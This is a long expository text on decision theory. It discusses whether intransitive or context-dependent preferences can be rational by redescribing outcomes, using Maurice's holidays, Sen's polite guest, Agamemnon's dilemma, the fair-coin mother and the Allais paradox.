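The philosopher James Dreier tried in 1996 to save the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice cares about. According to Mamou, Dreier thinks Maurice's preferences are rational if he really cares about how staying at home relates to the alternative of mountaineering, but irrational if he hasn't noticed that they form a cycle, or has noticed and doesn't mind.

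Dreier's test uses the preferences that Broome set aside as not practical. Maurice prefers home to Rome when those are his options, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, but he can imagine staying at home without being a coward. He passes the test if he would like that better than mountaineering. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle even after we split "home", and he can't defend them by appealing to cowardice.

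Mamou objects that a reasonable person can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She goes mountaineering instead of staying at home because she loves skiing, and goes to Rome instead of mountaineering because she loves the city. But she stays at home instead of going to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed in her own country makes her homesick. Nothing in this story suggests that she would ever prefer home to skiing, so she seems to fail the test.

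She fails, however, only because the test splits the wrong outcome. Her reason concerns Rome, so "Rome" is what we should split:

Rome instead of mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome instead of home.

The test now asks whether she would prefer Rome to home if she didn't get homesick there, and it seems that she would.

Mamou also describes Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she prefers staying home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering, because she is relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She passes the original test, but Mamou thinks she does so for the wrong reason, since her cycle comes from the relation between Rome and home. This objection is weaker, because Alanis enjoys her relief while she is at home, so it is a real difference between the two ways of staying there.

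Mamou foresees that Dreier could extend the test to every outcome that depends on the alternative, and replies that this would ask too much of people. With three options, each with two possible alternatives, a person would have six outcomes and fifteen pairs of outcomes to compare, but she could actually face only three of those choices. With ten options, she would have 4,005 pairs to compare and could face only 45.

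Filipović worries, conversely, that the test is too easy to pass. Herb may well say that he prefers getting a Fiat instead of a Renault both to getting a Volkswagen and to getting a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen. All his preferences are then transitive, and Dreier must accept them, although they seem no less circular than before.

Dreier's test also depends on the mental reading of preference. The behavioural reading, which Broome adopts in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), doesn't determine what someone prefers when the choice could never arise, so economists who use it can't apply the test.

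Economists could still test Maurice if they described his outcomes differently. If he mainly minds *looking* like a coward, they can give him a real choice between home and mountaineering in secret. If he still goes mountaineering, fear of looking like a coward is not the explanation. This test works because they describe the outcome by a feature it could have in other situations. If they had described it only as "home when the alternative is mountaineering", they could not have learned anything about it from any other choice.

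### Preferences and properties

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that our preferences are really about features like this. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema, but his mother wants to spend the evening with him and will be disappointed if he goes. John seems both to want and not to want the same thing. In Pettit's view, one property of going to the cinema attracts John and another puts him off, and decision theory leaves this out because it deals only with his attitude to going.

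If Pettit is right, Maurice doesn't have to examine fifteen pairs of outcomes. With the numbers above, all his preferences follow from how much he likes home, Rome and mountaineering, and how much he dislikes looking cowardly. The same dislike should affect other choices, such as whether he jumps off the high board when his friends are watching.

Pettit concludes that decision theory can't stand on its own because it needs some way of telling when two outcomes are the same. He thinks this must come from our ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. Mamou finds this last step unsupported. Filipović sets the proposal aside because Pettit also concludes that decision theory is not practical, which makes it hard to use as a theory of how people should choose.

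Properties alone don't rule out Herb's choices either, since "bought when Volkswagen was available" is a property of his Fiat shares. We still have to ask which properties matter to him, but that is at least a question about Herb, and it has an answer. Economists have built formal models of such reasons, including those of Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who takes the smaller apple out of politeness.

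### Making the description complete

Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory always assumes a complete description. A textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball lists only the money you could win, which assumes that you don't care about the colour itself. If you did, the description would have to include the colour too.

Maurice can't say both that "home, Rome, mountaineering" covers everything he cares about and that cowardice matters to him. He is irrational if that list is complete, but his preferences are consistent if he has to add cowardice. We can use decision theory to work out what follows from each description, but not which one is correct. Mamou thinks moderate Humeanism doesn't settle this either, so a moderate Humean can accept limits on how we describe outcomes, and step 6 of Broome's argument is false.

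Mamou wants a separate theory to choose the description. If one theory did both jobs, we couldn't tell whether someone had misdescribed her problem or reasoned badly about it. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difference. People read about a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. Mamou points out that these choices are inconsistent only if "saved" and "not die" mean the same to the people choosing. The choices probably are inconsistent, because few people are likely to care which words the form uses.

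One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives the same answer however finely we divide up an outcome. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is the average of its possible versions, weighted by how likely they are:

V(home) = P(coward | home) · V(home and coward) + P(not coward | home) · V(home and not coward).

If Maurice thinks there is an even chance that staying at home will make him look cowardly, then staying at home is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 to him, less than Rome and more than mountaineering. If he puts the chance at 20%, it is worth 2.5, more than either. For any fixed chance, staying at home has a single value, so it can't be part of a cycle.

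Mamou replies that when someone offers Maurice mountaineering, Maurice takes "home" to mean "home, looking like a coward". Reading more into an offer than its words contain may make him hard to deal with, but it need not make him irrational. Even if one insists that he should take the word at face value, we still need to know what he thinks he is choosing between.

Filipović doubts that any separate theory can do what Mamou wants. If the theory describes outcomes by what Maurice cares about, it must do the same for Herb, who cares which other shares are available. Filipović thinks every approach that relies only on the agent's own interests has this problem. The same interests determine both how to divide the outcomes and how to rank them, so the division and the ranking are unlikely to conflict. If the theory instead excludes some things people care about, it relies on claims about what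 is worth caring about, as Broome's does. Such claims may also vary between communities, because what looks cowardly in one may look sensible in another.

But an approach that relies on the agent's interests can still condemn people who have no concern that would explain their cycle, though it can't condemn someone who really has a strange concern. The four-year-olds in Bradbury and Ross's experiment are a likely example, since they probably lost track of their answers and didn't care which alternative they were turning down. This gives a moderate Humean an answer to step 4. However, she needs evidence about what people care about, and she can't condemn Herb if his odd concern turns out to be real. To condemn him even then, she would need something like Broome's justifiers, and would no longer be a Humean.

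### Selling Maurice his own holiday

A dealer can take money from Maurice even after we have split "home", which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid these questions by using money pumps to decide who is rational. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a ticket to Rome, and a little more to give up Rome and stay at home. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering ticket again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with his original ticket and less money.

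Broome thinks this trick is unfair. By offering mountaineering again, the dealer takes away Maurice's chance to stay at home without being a coward, and then charges him for escaping the result. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the dealer has no secret information and hasn't cheated, and that if transitivity is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it should protect them from deals like this.

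Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes that Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusion or adopt Mamou's reply to him and give up using money pumps to justify the axioms. Neither option is attractive to someone who thinks rationality is only consistency and needs to explain why consistency matters.

The dilemma is less serious if Maurice knows what offers are coming. He will see that if he gives up Rome, the dealer will offer mountaineering again and he will end up with a holiday worth only 1 to him. So he will pay once, keep his ticket to Rome and refuse to trade further. Gustafsson's money pump, in which the victim pays a penny to keep what she has, doesn't work on him either. He would first have the chance to pay to keep his mountaineering ticket, then to give it up and stay at home, and finally to exchange the ticket for Rome. Giving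 it up to stay at home would be cowardly, so he would refuse the first two offers and go to Rome without paying anything. His split outcomes form a consistent ranking that he can use to plan. Filipović's objection still applies if Maurice considers each offer only as it arrives.

### Keeping home as one outcome

Filipović prefers to treat "home" as a single outcome. In this proposal, an outcome is something a person could choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of what else was available. A stolen $100 and a $100 gift are still different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on what the person turned down. But staying at home is the same outcome whether or not Maurice could have gone mountaineering, and his fear of being a coward is one of his reasons for ranking it as he does. His preferences are therefore intransitive. Filipović thinks they may still be rational, and that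 transitivity is required only in some kinds of situation.

Other writers have also wanted to limit the axioms. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often do better to take the first acceptable option than to search for the best one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges rules for choosing by how well they work in a particular environment. Filipović suggests that Maurice could use a rule of this kind and accept the first holiday he finds good enough. He would stop trading there, so no dealer could exploit him. Exploitation also seems to be rare in practice. In 2016, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had used these people as money pumps.

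This proposal keeps outcomes close to things we can observe, and transitivity has clear content wherever it applies. But Maurice's holiday would depend on the order in which he hears about his options. If all three are acceptable and someone mentions mountaineering first, he will spend a week mountaineering, which frightens him, when he could have gone to Rome. With the split outcomes, he had a reason to choose Rome from all three, but the rule doesn't take that reason into account.

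The other axioms have similar counterexamples, so limiting transitivity would not be enough. Filipović admits that if we weakened every axiom enough to allow all the counterexamples, the resulting theory would constrain very little. Filipović therefore wants different rules for different situations, but leaves the question of which rules apply in which situations to later work. Until someone answers it, we can't tell from this proposal whether Herb is being irrational or is in a situation where transitivity doesn't apply.

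## The polite guest: models of choice that include reasons

A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she takes the small one because she thinks it would be rude to take the big one. Her choices go in a circle: big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple.

Mamou credits this example to the economist Amartya Sen. As with Maurice's holidays, we can remove the cycle by splitting the outcome "big apple". Broome would then ask whether politeness is worth caring about. Other theorists have tried to put the guest's reason into the model, so that the model also has implications for choices she hasn't made yet.

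### Sen's argument about consistency

In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it but takes nothing because she doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

Economists usually require that if someone chooses an option from a large menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The polite guest breaks this rule by taking an apple when the options are that apple, another apple and nothing, but taking nothing when the options are only that apple and nothing. Yet anyone who knows that she thinks it rude to take the last apple can see that she acted on the same principle both times.

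Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of a purely internal test of consistency is confused. We can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other until we have some view of what the chooser was trying to do. Choices can also pass the economists' test and still fail the chooser's own standard, as when a guest who is trying never to take the last apple takes one from each basket.

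A menu can also affect a choice by giving information. In an example from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. Perhaps frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Suppose the diner values a good steak at 10, chicken at 6 and a bad steak at 0. If she puts the chance of a good steak at 50%, steak is worth 5 to her and she orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 80%, steak is worth 8 and she orders it. Her beliefs have changed, but her utility function hasn't. The guest with the apples has learned nothing about how they taste, so this doesn't explain her choice.

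### Properties and a single ranking

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a way to write down the outside information that Sen thought we needed. They start with options and contexts. A context K is a situation of choice, which includes the menu and may include other details, such as the music in a shop. Options have properties in contexts, and these come in three kinds:

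- An *option property*, such as being a small fruit, belongs to an option in every context.
- A *context property*, such as there being chocolate in the basket, depends only on the context.
- A *relational property*, such as being the largest slice on the plate, depends on both.

An agent cares about only some of these properties. M(K) is the set of properties that motivate her in context K, and P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has there. She therefore sees x as the bundle of properties that are in both sets:

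x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K).

She also has a ranking ≥ of bundles, which is the same in every context. She chooses the options whose bundles come highest:

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}.

To apply this to the guest, call an apple "greedy" if a smaller apple is on offer. This is a relational property. In every context, let M(K) = {big apple, orange, small apple, greedy}.

| Fruit on offer | How she sees it | What she takes |
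|---|---|---|
| Big apple, orange | {big apple}, {orange} | Big apple |
| Orange, small apple | {orange}, {small apple} | Orange |
| Big apple, small apple | {big apple, greedy}, {small apple} | Small apple |

One ranking produces all three choices:

{big apple} > {orange} > {small apple} > {big apple, greedy}.

So far this only restates the split outcome in new notation, but we can also use it to make predictions, because an apple can be greedy on other menus. If the host offers two equally big apples and an orange, neither apple is greedy, and the guest should take one of them. If he offers the big apple, the small apple and the orange, the big apple is greedy, and she should take the orange. The second prediction assumes that her ranking is transitive, because she has never had to choose between an orange and a greedy apple.

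Dietrich and List argue against defining the options as bundles from the start, because a modeller doesn't know in advance how the agent sees the options. Defining them that way would also treat a slice of cake as two different slices if it is the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, though in a plain sense it is the same slice.

### Caring about the context and being swayed by it

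Dietrich and List use four imaginary people to distinguish two ways context can matter. Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of any kind, and otherwise takes the largest. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets, but if there is chocolate in the basket, the smell makes him hungry and he wants the largest. William is as polite as Pauline unless he smells chocolate, which makes him stop caring about politeness.

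| | Two small apples and a big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | A small apple | A small apple |
| Coco | Any of them | Banana |
| William | A small apple | Banana |

Pauline always cares about the same things, but one of them, politeness, depends on what else is in the basket. Coco and William care about different things in different contexts. Dietrich and List suggest that people like Pauline are often sophisticated, while people like Coco and William often have limited rationality. In another of their examples, a professor votes for a university reform if the dean followed the proper procedure, and against it otherwise. The reform would have the same effects either way, but the professor always cares about how it came about.

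However, choices alone can't show whether a person's motives vary with the context. Dietrich and List prove that for any agent whose motives do vary, another agent with constant motives would make exactly the same choices. Coco's motives might be constant but unusual. He might always care about both size and whether there is chocolate in the basket, and rank {big, chocolate on offer} above {small, chocolate on offer} while being indifferent between {big} and {small}.

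The two accounts of Coco may lead to different predictions in new situations, and other evidence can help us choose between them. Dietrich and List mention interviews, measurements of brain activity, and a preference for explanations with few motives. They suspect that people can report what they care about more reliably than what made them care. Coco might tell us that he wanted a big fruit without knowing that the smell of chocolate was the cause.

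### What the model forbids

Whether choices fit the model depends on the list of properties that a modeller may use. Given such a list, Dietrich and List state three axioms:

1. If two options have the same listed properties in a context, the agent chooses both or neither. (Choosing both means that they tie.)
2. If two contexts offer the same bundles of listed properties, the agent chooses the same bundles in both.
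3. Suppose that a bundle is on offer in some context and that, for each bundle on offer there, the agent has in some context chosen the first while the second was available. Then she chooses the first bundle in this context too.

They prove that some set of motives and some ranking can explain an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy the first and third axioms. The third axiom implies the second.

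For example, suppose we list only the four properties we used for the guest with the apples. Another guest takes the orange when offered an orange and one big apple, but takes an apple when offered an orange and two big apples. Both menus offer the bundles {big apple} and {orange}, but he chooses a different bundle from each, so he violates the second axiom. No ranking of these bundles can explain his choices. We would have to add a property, such as being the last of its kind, and so attribute a different rule of politeness to him.

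The axioms don't require the ranking to be transitive. If we take "greedy" off the list, the first guest's three choices still fit the model, because her ranking of the three fruits could be circular. But if she also chooses from all three fruits together, her choices no longer fit, whichever fruit she takes. If she takes the orange, for example, the third axiom implies that she should also have been willing to take it when the only other fruit was the big apple, and she wasn't.

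The model becomes vacuous if its list of properties can describe each option by its alternatives, as Herb described his Fiat shares. Dietrich and List answer that a modeller should include only properties that could plausibly matter to the agent. Their restriction concerns the agent's psychology, whereas Broome's limits on redescription concern what it is rational to care about.

They also argue that every scientific theory needs auxiliary assumptions of this kind. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. The ordinary theory of choice also relies on an assumption about what the options are, but economists often leave it unstated. The comparison with Vulcan suggests that such assumptions are respectable when they can be tested. Astronomers could search the sky for Vulcan,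 and a host can test for politeness by leaving the room while the guest chooses.

### How many rankings it takes

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how much we can say about a record of choices when we don't know what the options are or what the chooser might care about. They imagine someone who picks exactly one option from every possible menu drawn from N options, and look for a set of rankings such that every pick is the best on its menu by at least one of them. The smallest number of rankings needed is a measure of how complicated her behaviour is.

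N rankings are always enough, because we can put a different option at the top of each one and explain every pick by the ranking it tops. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 are enough. Suppose b is an option she doesn't pick from the full menu. We can write one ranking for each other option a, with a first and b second. If she picks a from some menu, a's ranking explains it. If she picks b, the menu isn't the full one, so it lacks some option x. In x's ranking, b comes second only to x, so b is the best option on that menu.

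Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. Suppose N − 2 rankings explained all of someone's choices. We could then arrange for each ranking to have a different option at the top, which leaves two options that top none of them. We can label these a and b so that a beats b in at most half of the rankings. She could never pick a from a menu that contains a, b and the top options of the rankings in which a beats b, because in every ranking either b or the ranking's top option beats a. But there are at least 2 to the power (N − 2)/2 such menus, and someone who picked at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues' calculation implies that with 20 options, fewer than 0.2% of all choice patterns need fewer than 19 rankings.

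A theory that uses fewer rankings explains more because it rules out more patterns of choice. With three options there are 24 possible patterns. A single ranking can produce only 6 of them, so if someone's choices fit one, we have learned something about that person. Two rankings can produce all 24. With four options there are 20,736 patterns. A single ranking can produce only 24 of them, but three rankings can produce them all. With N options, a theorist who may use N − 1 rankings can fit any choices a person makes, so the fit is no evidence for the theory.

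If the guest with the apples takes the orange when she can have any of the three fruits, two rankings explain all her choices. One ranks the orange first, then the small apple, then the big apple, and applies to most menus. The other puts the big apple on top and applies when the only alternative is an orange. But two rankings would explain *any* choices among three fruits. If we believe that she is being polite, it must be because of what we know about manners or have seen her choose from larger baskets.

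For some simple rules of choice, Kalai and colleagues work out how the number of rankings depends on N:

| Rule of choice | Rankings needed | With 400 options |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 1 | 1 |
| Use one ranking if frog's legs are on the menu and another if not | 2 | 2 |
| Take the second best | log₂N, rounded up | 9 |
| Take the middle one, as a centrist voter might | More than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 | 281 to 381 |
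| Almost any pattern, when N is large | N − 1 | 399 |

The number of rankings is a poor guide to how easy some of these rules are to understand. Someone at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs another ranking each time the number of possible slices doubles. In Dietrich and List's model, she needs only one motive besides size, to avoid the largest slice on the plate. The voter who always picks the middle candidate also has an easily understood aim, but needs nearly as many rankings as someone who chooses at random.

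Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude. They point out that two rankings explain the diner well partly because a simple rule determines when she uses each one. They also agree with Sen that if we know someone cares about looking greedy, we should include this in the outcomes, even if a few rankings would fit her choices without it. They recommend counting rankings when we know nothing beyond the choices.

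### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In all these cases something in the world differs between the choices, such as which fruit the guest leaves for her host. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that someone can rationally value the very same act differently under two descriptions. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's tragedy. Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will send one only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez describes his preferences as follows:

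following Artemis's will ≻ failing his ships and people ≻ murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that the first and the last are the same act. His preferences therefore seem to violate extensionality, the principle that how we describe an outcome should not affect how we value it. People in the disease experiment also violated it when they answered differently about lives saved and lives lost. But people who make that mistake typically revise their answers when someone points it out, whereas Agamemnon has no mistake to correct because he knew all along that both descriptions fit one act.

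Bermúdez defends such preferences by arguing that we never choose between bare outcomes, only between outcomes seen in a certain way. Agamemnon ranks three outcomes seen in certain ways, and his ranking has no cycle. What counts as a reason also depends on how we see an outcome. Someone who thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience will hardly notice the reasons against it. In a hard case, a rational person should respond to all the reasons, so he has to look at the act in more than one way. If he values it differently each time, Bermúdez thinks the resulting preferences are rational because they come from deliberating well.

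Bermúdez applies the same idea to people who struggle with temptation, like the chooser who reverses her preference as a reward comes near. When the smaller reward tempts her, she may still prefer "having resisted temptation" to it, even though this is just another description of waiting for the larger one. Some evidence suggests that descriptions help people wait. In a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker, children could have a small treat immediately or a bigger one if they waited. Those who thought of the treats as white clouds or brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought of them as chewy or crunchy.

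### Objections to Bermúdez

Dietrich and List's model can represent Agamemnon's preferences if different reasons motivate him in different contexts. Suppose that only obedience and the fate of the fleet motivate him while the prophet is speaking, and that only Iphigenia's death and the fate of the fleet do when he sees her. Then a single ranking, {obeys Artemis} > {fails the fleet} > {kills his daughter}, makes him favour the sacrifice in the first context and refuse it in the second, much as William's preferences change when he smells chocolate. But Bermúdez's Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind at once, so he sees the sacrifice as {obeys Artemis, kills his daughter}. The ranking doesn't include that bundle, so it doesn't determine whether he should go ahead.

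In a related criticism, Zultan (2022) argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences between aspects of an outcome with preferences between outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, so he has to trade them off, like someone who likes a flat's location but not its rent. Descriptions can affect this trade-off without making his preferences cyclic. But Zultan accepts that a description can sometimes change how a person perceives a particular aspect.

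Lau argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently order tea in a café where the coffee is watery and overpriced. Likewise, Agamemnon can prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, other things being equal, and still judge that in this case he should sacrifice her. That judgement is about the whole act, and it stays the same however he describes the act.

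Lau answers the argument about temptation in a similar way. If resisting temptation is valuable, that value was always part of what the chooser would get by waiting. A chooser who redescribes the larger reward and comes to prefer it is correcting an earlier underestimate. Lau also doubts that thoughts of virtue have much influence on people who are being tempted.

Lau accepts that it can be rational to let a description guide a choice. Some projects may succeed only if a person approaches them in the right frame of mind, for example by believing that she can improve her abilities. But then approaching the project in that frame of mind and approaching it in another are two options with different prospects, so she can rank them differently without violating extensionality. This is ordinary redescription, and it works because her attitude has effects. It doesn't help Agamemnon, because Iphigenia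 dies however he thinks of the sacrifice.

The objections from Zultan and Lau assume that Agamemnon will have an overall preference once he has considered everything. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, think he may not. They sympathise with Bermúdez's conclusions but trace them to the completeness axiom, which requires that an agent can compare any two prospects. They argue that two equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice only if the agent's preferences are complete and neither description reveals extra information. A speaker who calls a glass half empty, for instance, may suggest that it used to be full.

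Preferences can be incomplete because a person's values are imprecise. Someone might think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without being able to name an exact figure. If the wording of an offer leads her to sell it for $6, she hasn't chosen something she ranks below the mug. Sher and McKenzie warn that repeated choices are harder to defend. If another wording then led her to buy the mug back for $9, each trade would be within her range, but she would have lost $3.

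Preferences can also be incomplete because a person's values conflict. Sher and McKenzie's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. He could rank the two options as a son or as a citizen, but he had no principle for combining the rankings. As Bermúdez says, he had to take both points of view to understand his choice. If Agamemnon is in the same position, he has no overall preference between the sacrifice and the alternative, so neither choice goes against his overall ranking, even if the way the options are described determines which one he makes. He would then violate completeness, and no single utility function would represent his preferences. Sher and McKenzie add that the leading formal models can't show him how to reconcile his values, because they start from complete preferences, as though he had already reconciled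 them.

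## The mother with one treat: fairness, regret and chance

A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either child outright, because the toss gives both a chance. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, adapted this example from the economist Peter Diamond, who used a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Harsanyi's view implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to either person outright.

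If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", they have the same utility, say 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it can't be better than the other options.

The mother violates the independence axiom. She prefers a fair toss to giving Abbie the treat, so the axiom requires her to keep that preference after we mix an even chance of Ben getting the treat into both options. Giving Abbie the treat then becomes a fair toss, and the fair toss becomes a lottery that Ben wins three times out of four. The axiom therefore requires her to prefer the lopsided lottery to the fair toss, but she prefers the fair toss.

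The mother in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* slightly prefers giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but would still rather toss a coin, so she isn't using the coin just to break a tie. Suppose giving it to Ben is worth 1 to her and giving it to Abbie is worth 0.9. The toss should then be worth 0.95, which is less than giving it to Ben. We can make her preference consistent with expected utility theory by splitting the outcomes. If "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is worth 1.2 and "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is worth 1.1, the toss is worth 1.15 and she maximises expected utility by choosing it.

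Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, offer a more general explanation: a half-chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. If, for example, giving a child a chance p is worth √p, then the fair toss gives each child a chance worth 0.71, or 1.41 together, while giving one child the treat for certain is worth 1. The lopsided lottery is worth 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37, so this assumption also explains why the mother prefers the fair toss to it. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether we should add chances to the outcomes or give up the axiom.

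In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley identify a principle, Chance Neutrality, that the mother rejects. It implies that if Abbie gets the treat, it shouldn't matter how likely she was to get it. They prove that anyone who accepts this principle, and whose degrees of belief match the known chances, must value a half-chance of a good at exactly half the value of the good itself.

### Whether to toss again

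Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abbie wins. The mother can now give her the treat or toss again. Before the toss, the mother preferred tossing to giving Abbie the treat. If she still does, she will toss again, and she will have the same reason to do so after every toss, so neither child will ever get the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again whenever Abbie wins but not when Ben does, Abbie's overall chance is only 1/4 and Ben's is 3/4. This answer doesn't cover a mother who would have tossed again whoever won, since both children would still have an even chance. They also mention that the treat is Abbie's once she has won it, which does cover that case.

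On either answer, the mother can be time-consistent. She can rank "Abbie gets the treat after winning the toss" above "a second toss after Abbie has won", both before and after the coin lands, provided that the outcomes include what happened earlier. Critics who argue that people like her will abandon their plans usually assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replied that this assumption begs the question, because it separates the future from the past in the same way that these people refuse to separate the possible results of a gamble.

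In a harder case, adapted from one of Bradley and Stefánsson's, the mother can give the whole treat to a cousin or toss a coin between Abbie and Ben. If she tosses, the winner gets the treat minus a crumb. Beforehand, she may think that giving two children a chance is worth losing a crumb. But after Abbie wins, the mother can still give the cousin the whole treat instead. If she considers only how much of the treat gets eaten, she will choose the cousin. If she foresees this, she will see no point in tossing and will give the cousin the treat at the start.

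Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she can foresee all this and still toss. In their view, Abbie and Ben both benefit from having had a chance, and giving the treat to the cousin would destroy that benefit, so she will still want to honour the result. This argument requires that Ben benefits from having had a chance even though he lost the toss. People who value chances only for what they lead to will deny that.

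The mother also has a reason to avoid information. If she learned how the coin had landed before deciding which child had heads, she could no longer use that toss to give them equal chances. Her aversion to free information follows from her wish to be fair, although some theorists treat such an aversion as a sign of irrationality.

### Refusing a sure million

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published another challenge to independence. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D:

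| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | £1 million | £5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | £1 million | £1 million |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because both are risky and D has the bigger prize. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their results differ. A and B have the same result in the first column, and so do C and D. Without that column, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

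Savage himself made the forbidden choices when he first saw the problem, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He then persuaded himself that he had made an error.

Suppose that nothing is worth 0, £1 million is worth 1 and £5 million is worth 1.2. The expected utilities are:

- A: 1
- B: 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.01
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
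- D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

Someone with these utilities should choose B and D. No other utilities would make A better than B and also D better than C, because the first preference requires 0.11 × u(£1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

But someone who gets nothing from B has turned down a sure million, and may regret it bitterly. If the value of this outcome is x, B is now worth 1.01 + 0.01x, which is less than 1 when x is below −1. Getting nothing from D still has a value of 0, because D's alternative was not a sure million. With x = −2, for example, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99, while D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11, so the usual choices of A and D maximise expected utility.

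With these utilities, the regret has to be worse than missing out on a million. If £5 million were worth only 1.11, any x below −0.1 would be enough. Whether regret is a plausible explanation therefore depends on how much more the person values the larger prize.

Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, describes a different repair, which adds a bonus to each result of A because A has no risk. With the original utilities, any bonus above 0.01 makes A better than B. The two repairs can predict different choices. Suppose we reduce B's chance of nothing to 0.1% and raise its chance of £5 million to 10.9%. If regret still makes the bad outcome worth −2, B is worth about 1.019, which is more than A's value of 1. Someone who instead gives certainty a bonus of 0.05 values A at 1.05 and B at about 1.021, so she still chooses A.

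Regret also can't explain every preference for safety. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near death whose children will get the money and never learn how they came by it. She won't live to regret a bad result, but she may still prefer A to B and D to C. To represent her preferences, we would have to describe B's bad outcome as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk".

### Acts that can't exist

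These repairs cause trouble for Savage's theorem, much as free redescription does for von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Savage's proof assumes that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act that the person can rank. This rectangular field assumption, as it is called, implies that for every outcome there is an act that yields it in every state.

One of the mother's outcomes is now "Ben gets the treat by winning a fair toss". The assumption requires an act that yields this outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, but if Ben wins either way, the toss isn't fair. The bonus for certainty causes a similar problem, because the assumption requires an act that yields "£1 million without any risk" in one state and nothing in another.

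Faria adds that the assumption could bring back Allais's problem. If the person's ranking must include the original four acts, whose outcomes are only amounts of money, she may still rank them in the way expected utility theory forbids.

According to Faria, Broome acknowledged in *Weighing Goods* that such acts seem causally impossible, so a person may have no preferences about them. But he didn't think this was a serious objection to expected utility theory. The formula for expected utility doesn't imply the rectangular field assumption, so a person can maximise expected utility even if the assumption is false. Broome also thought someone could probably prove the same result without the assumption, but he didn't provide a proof.

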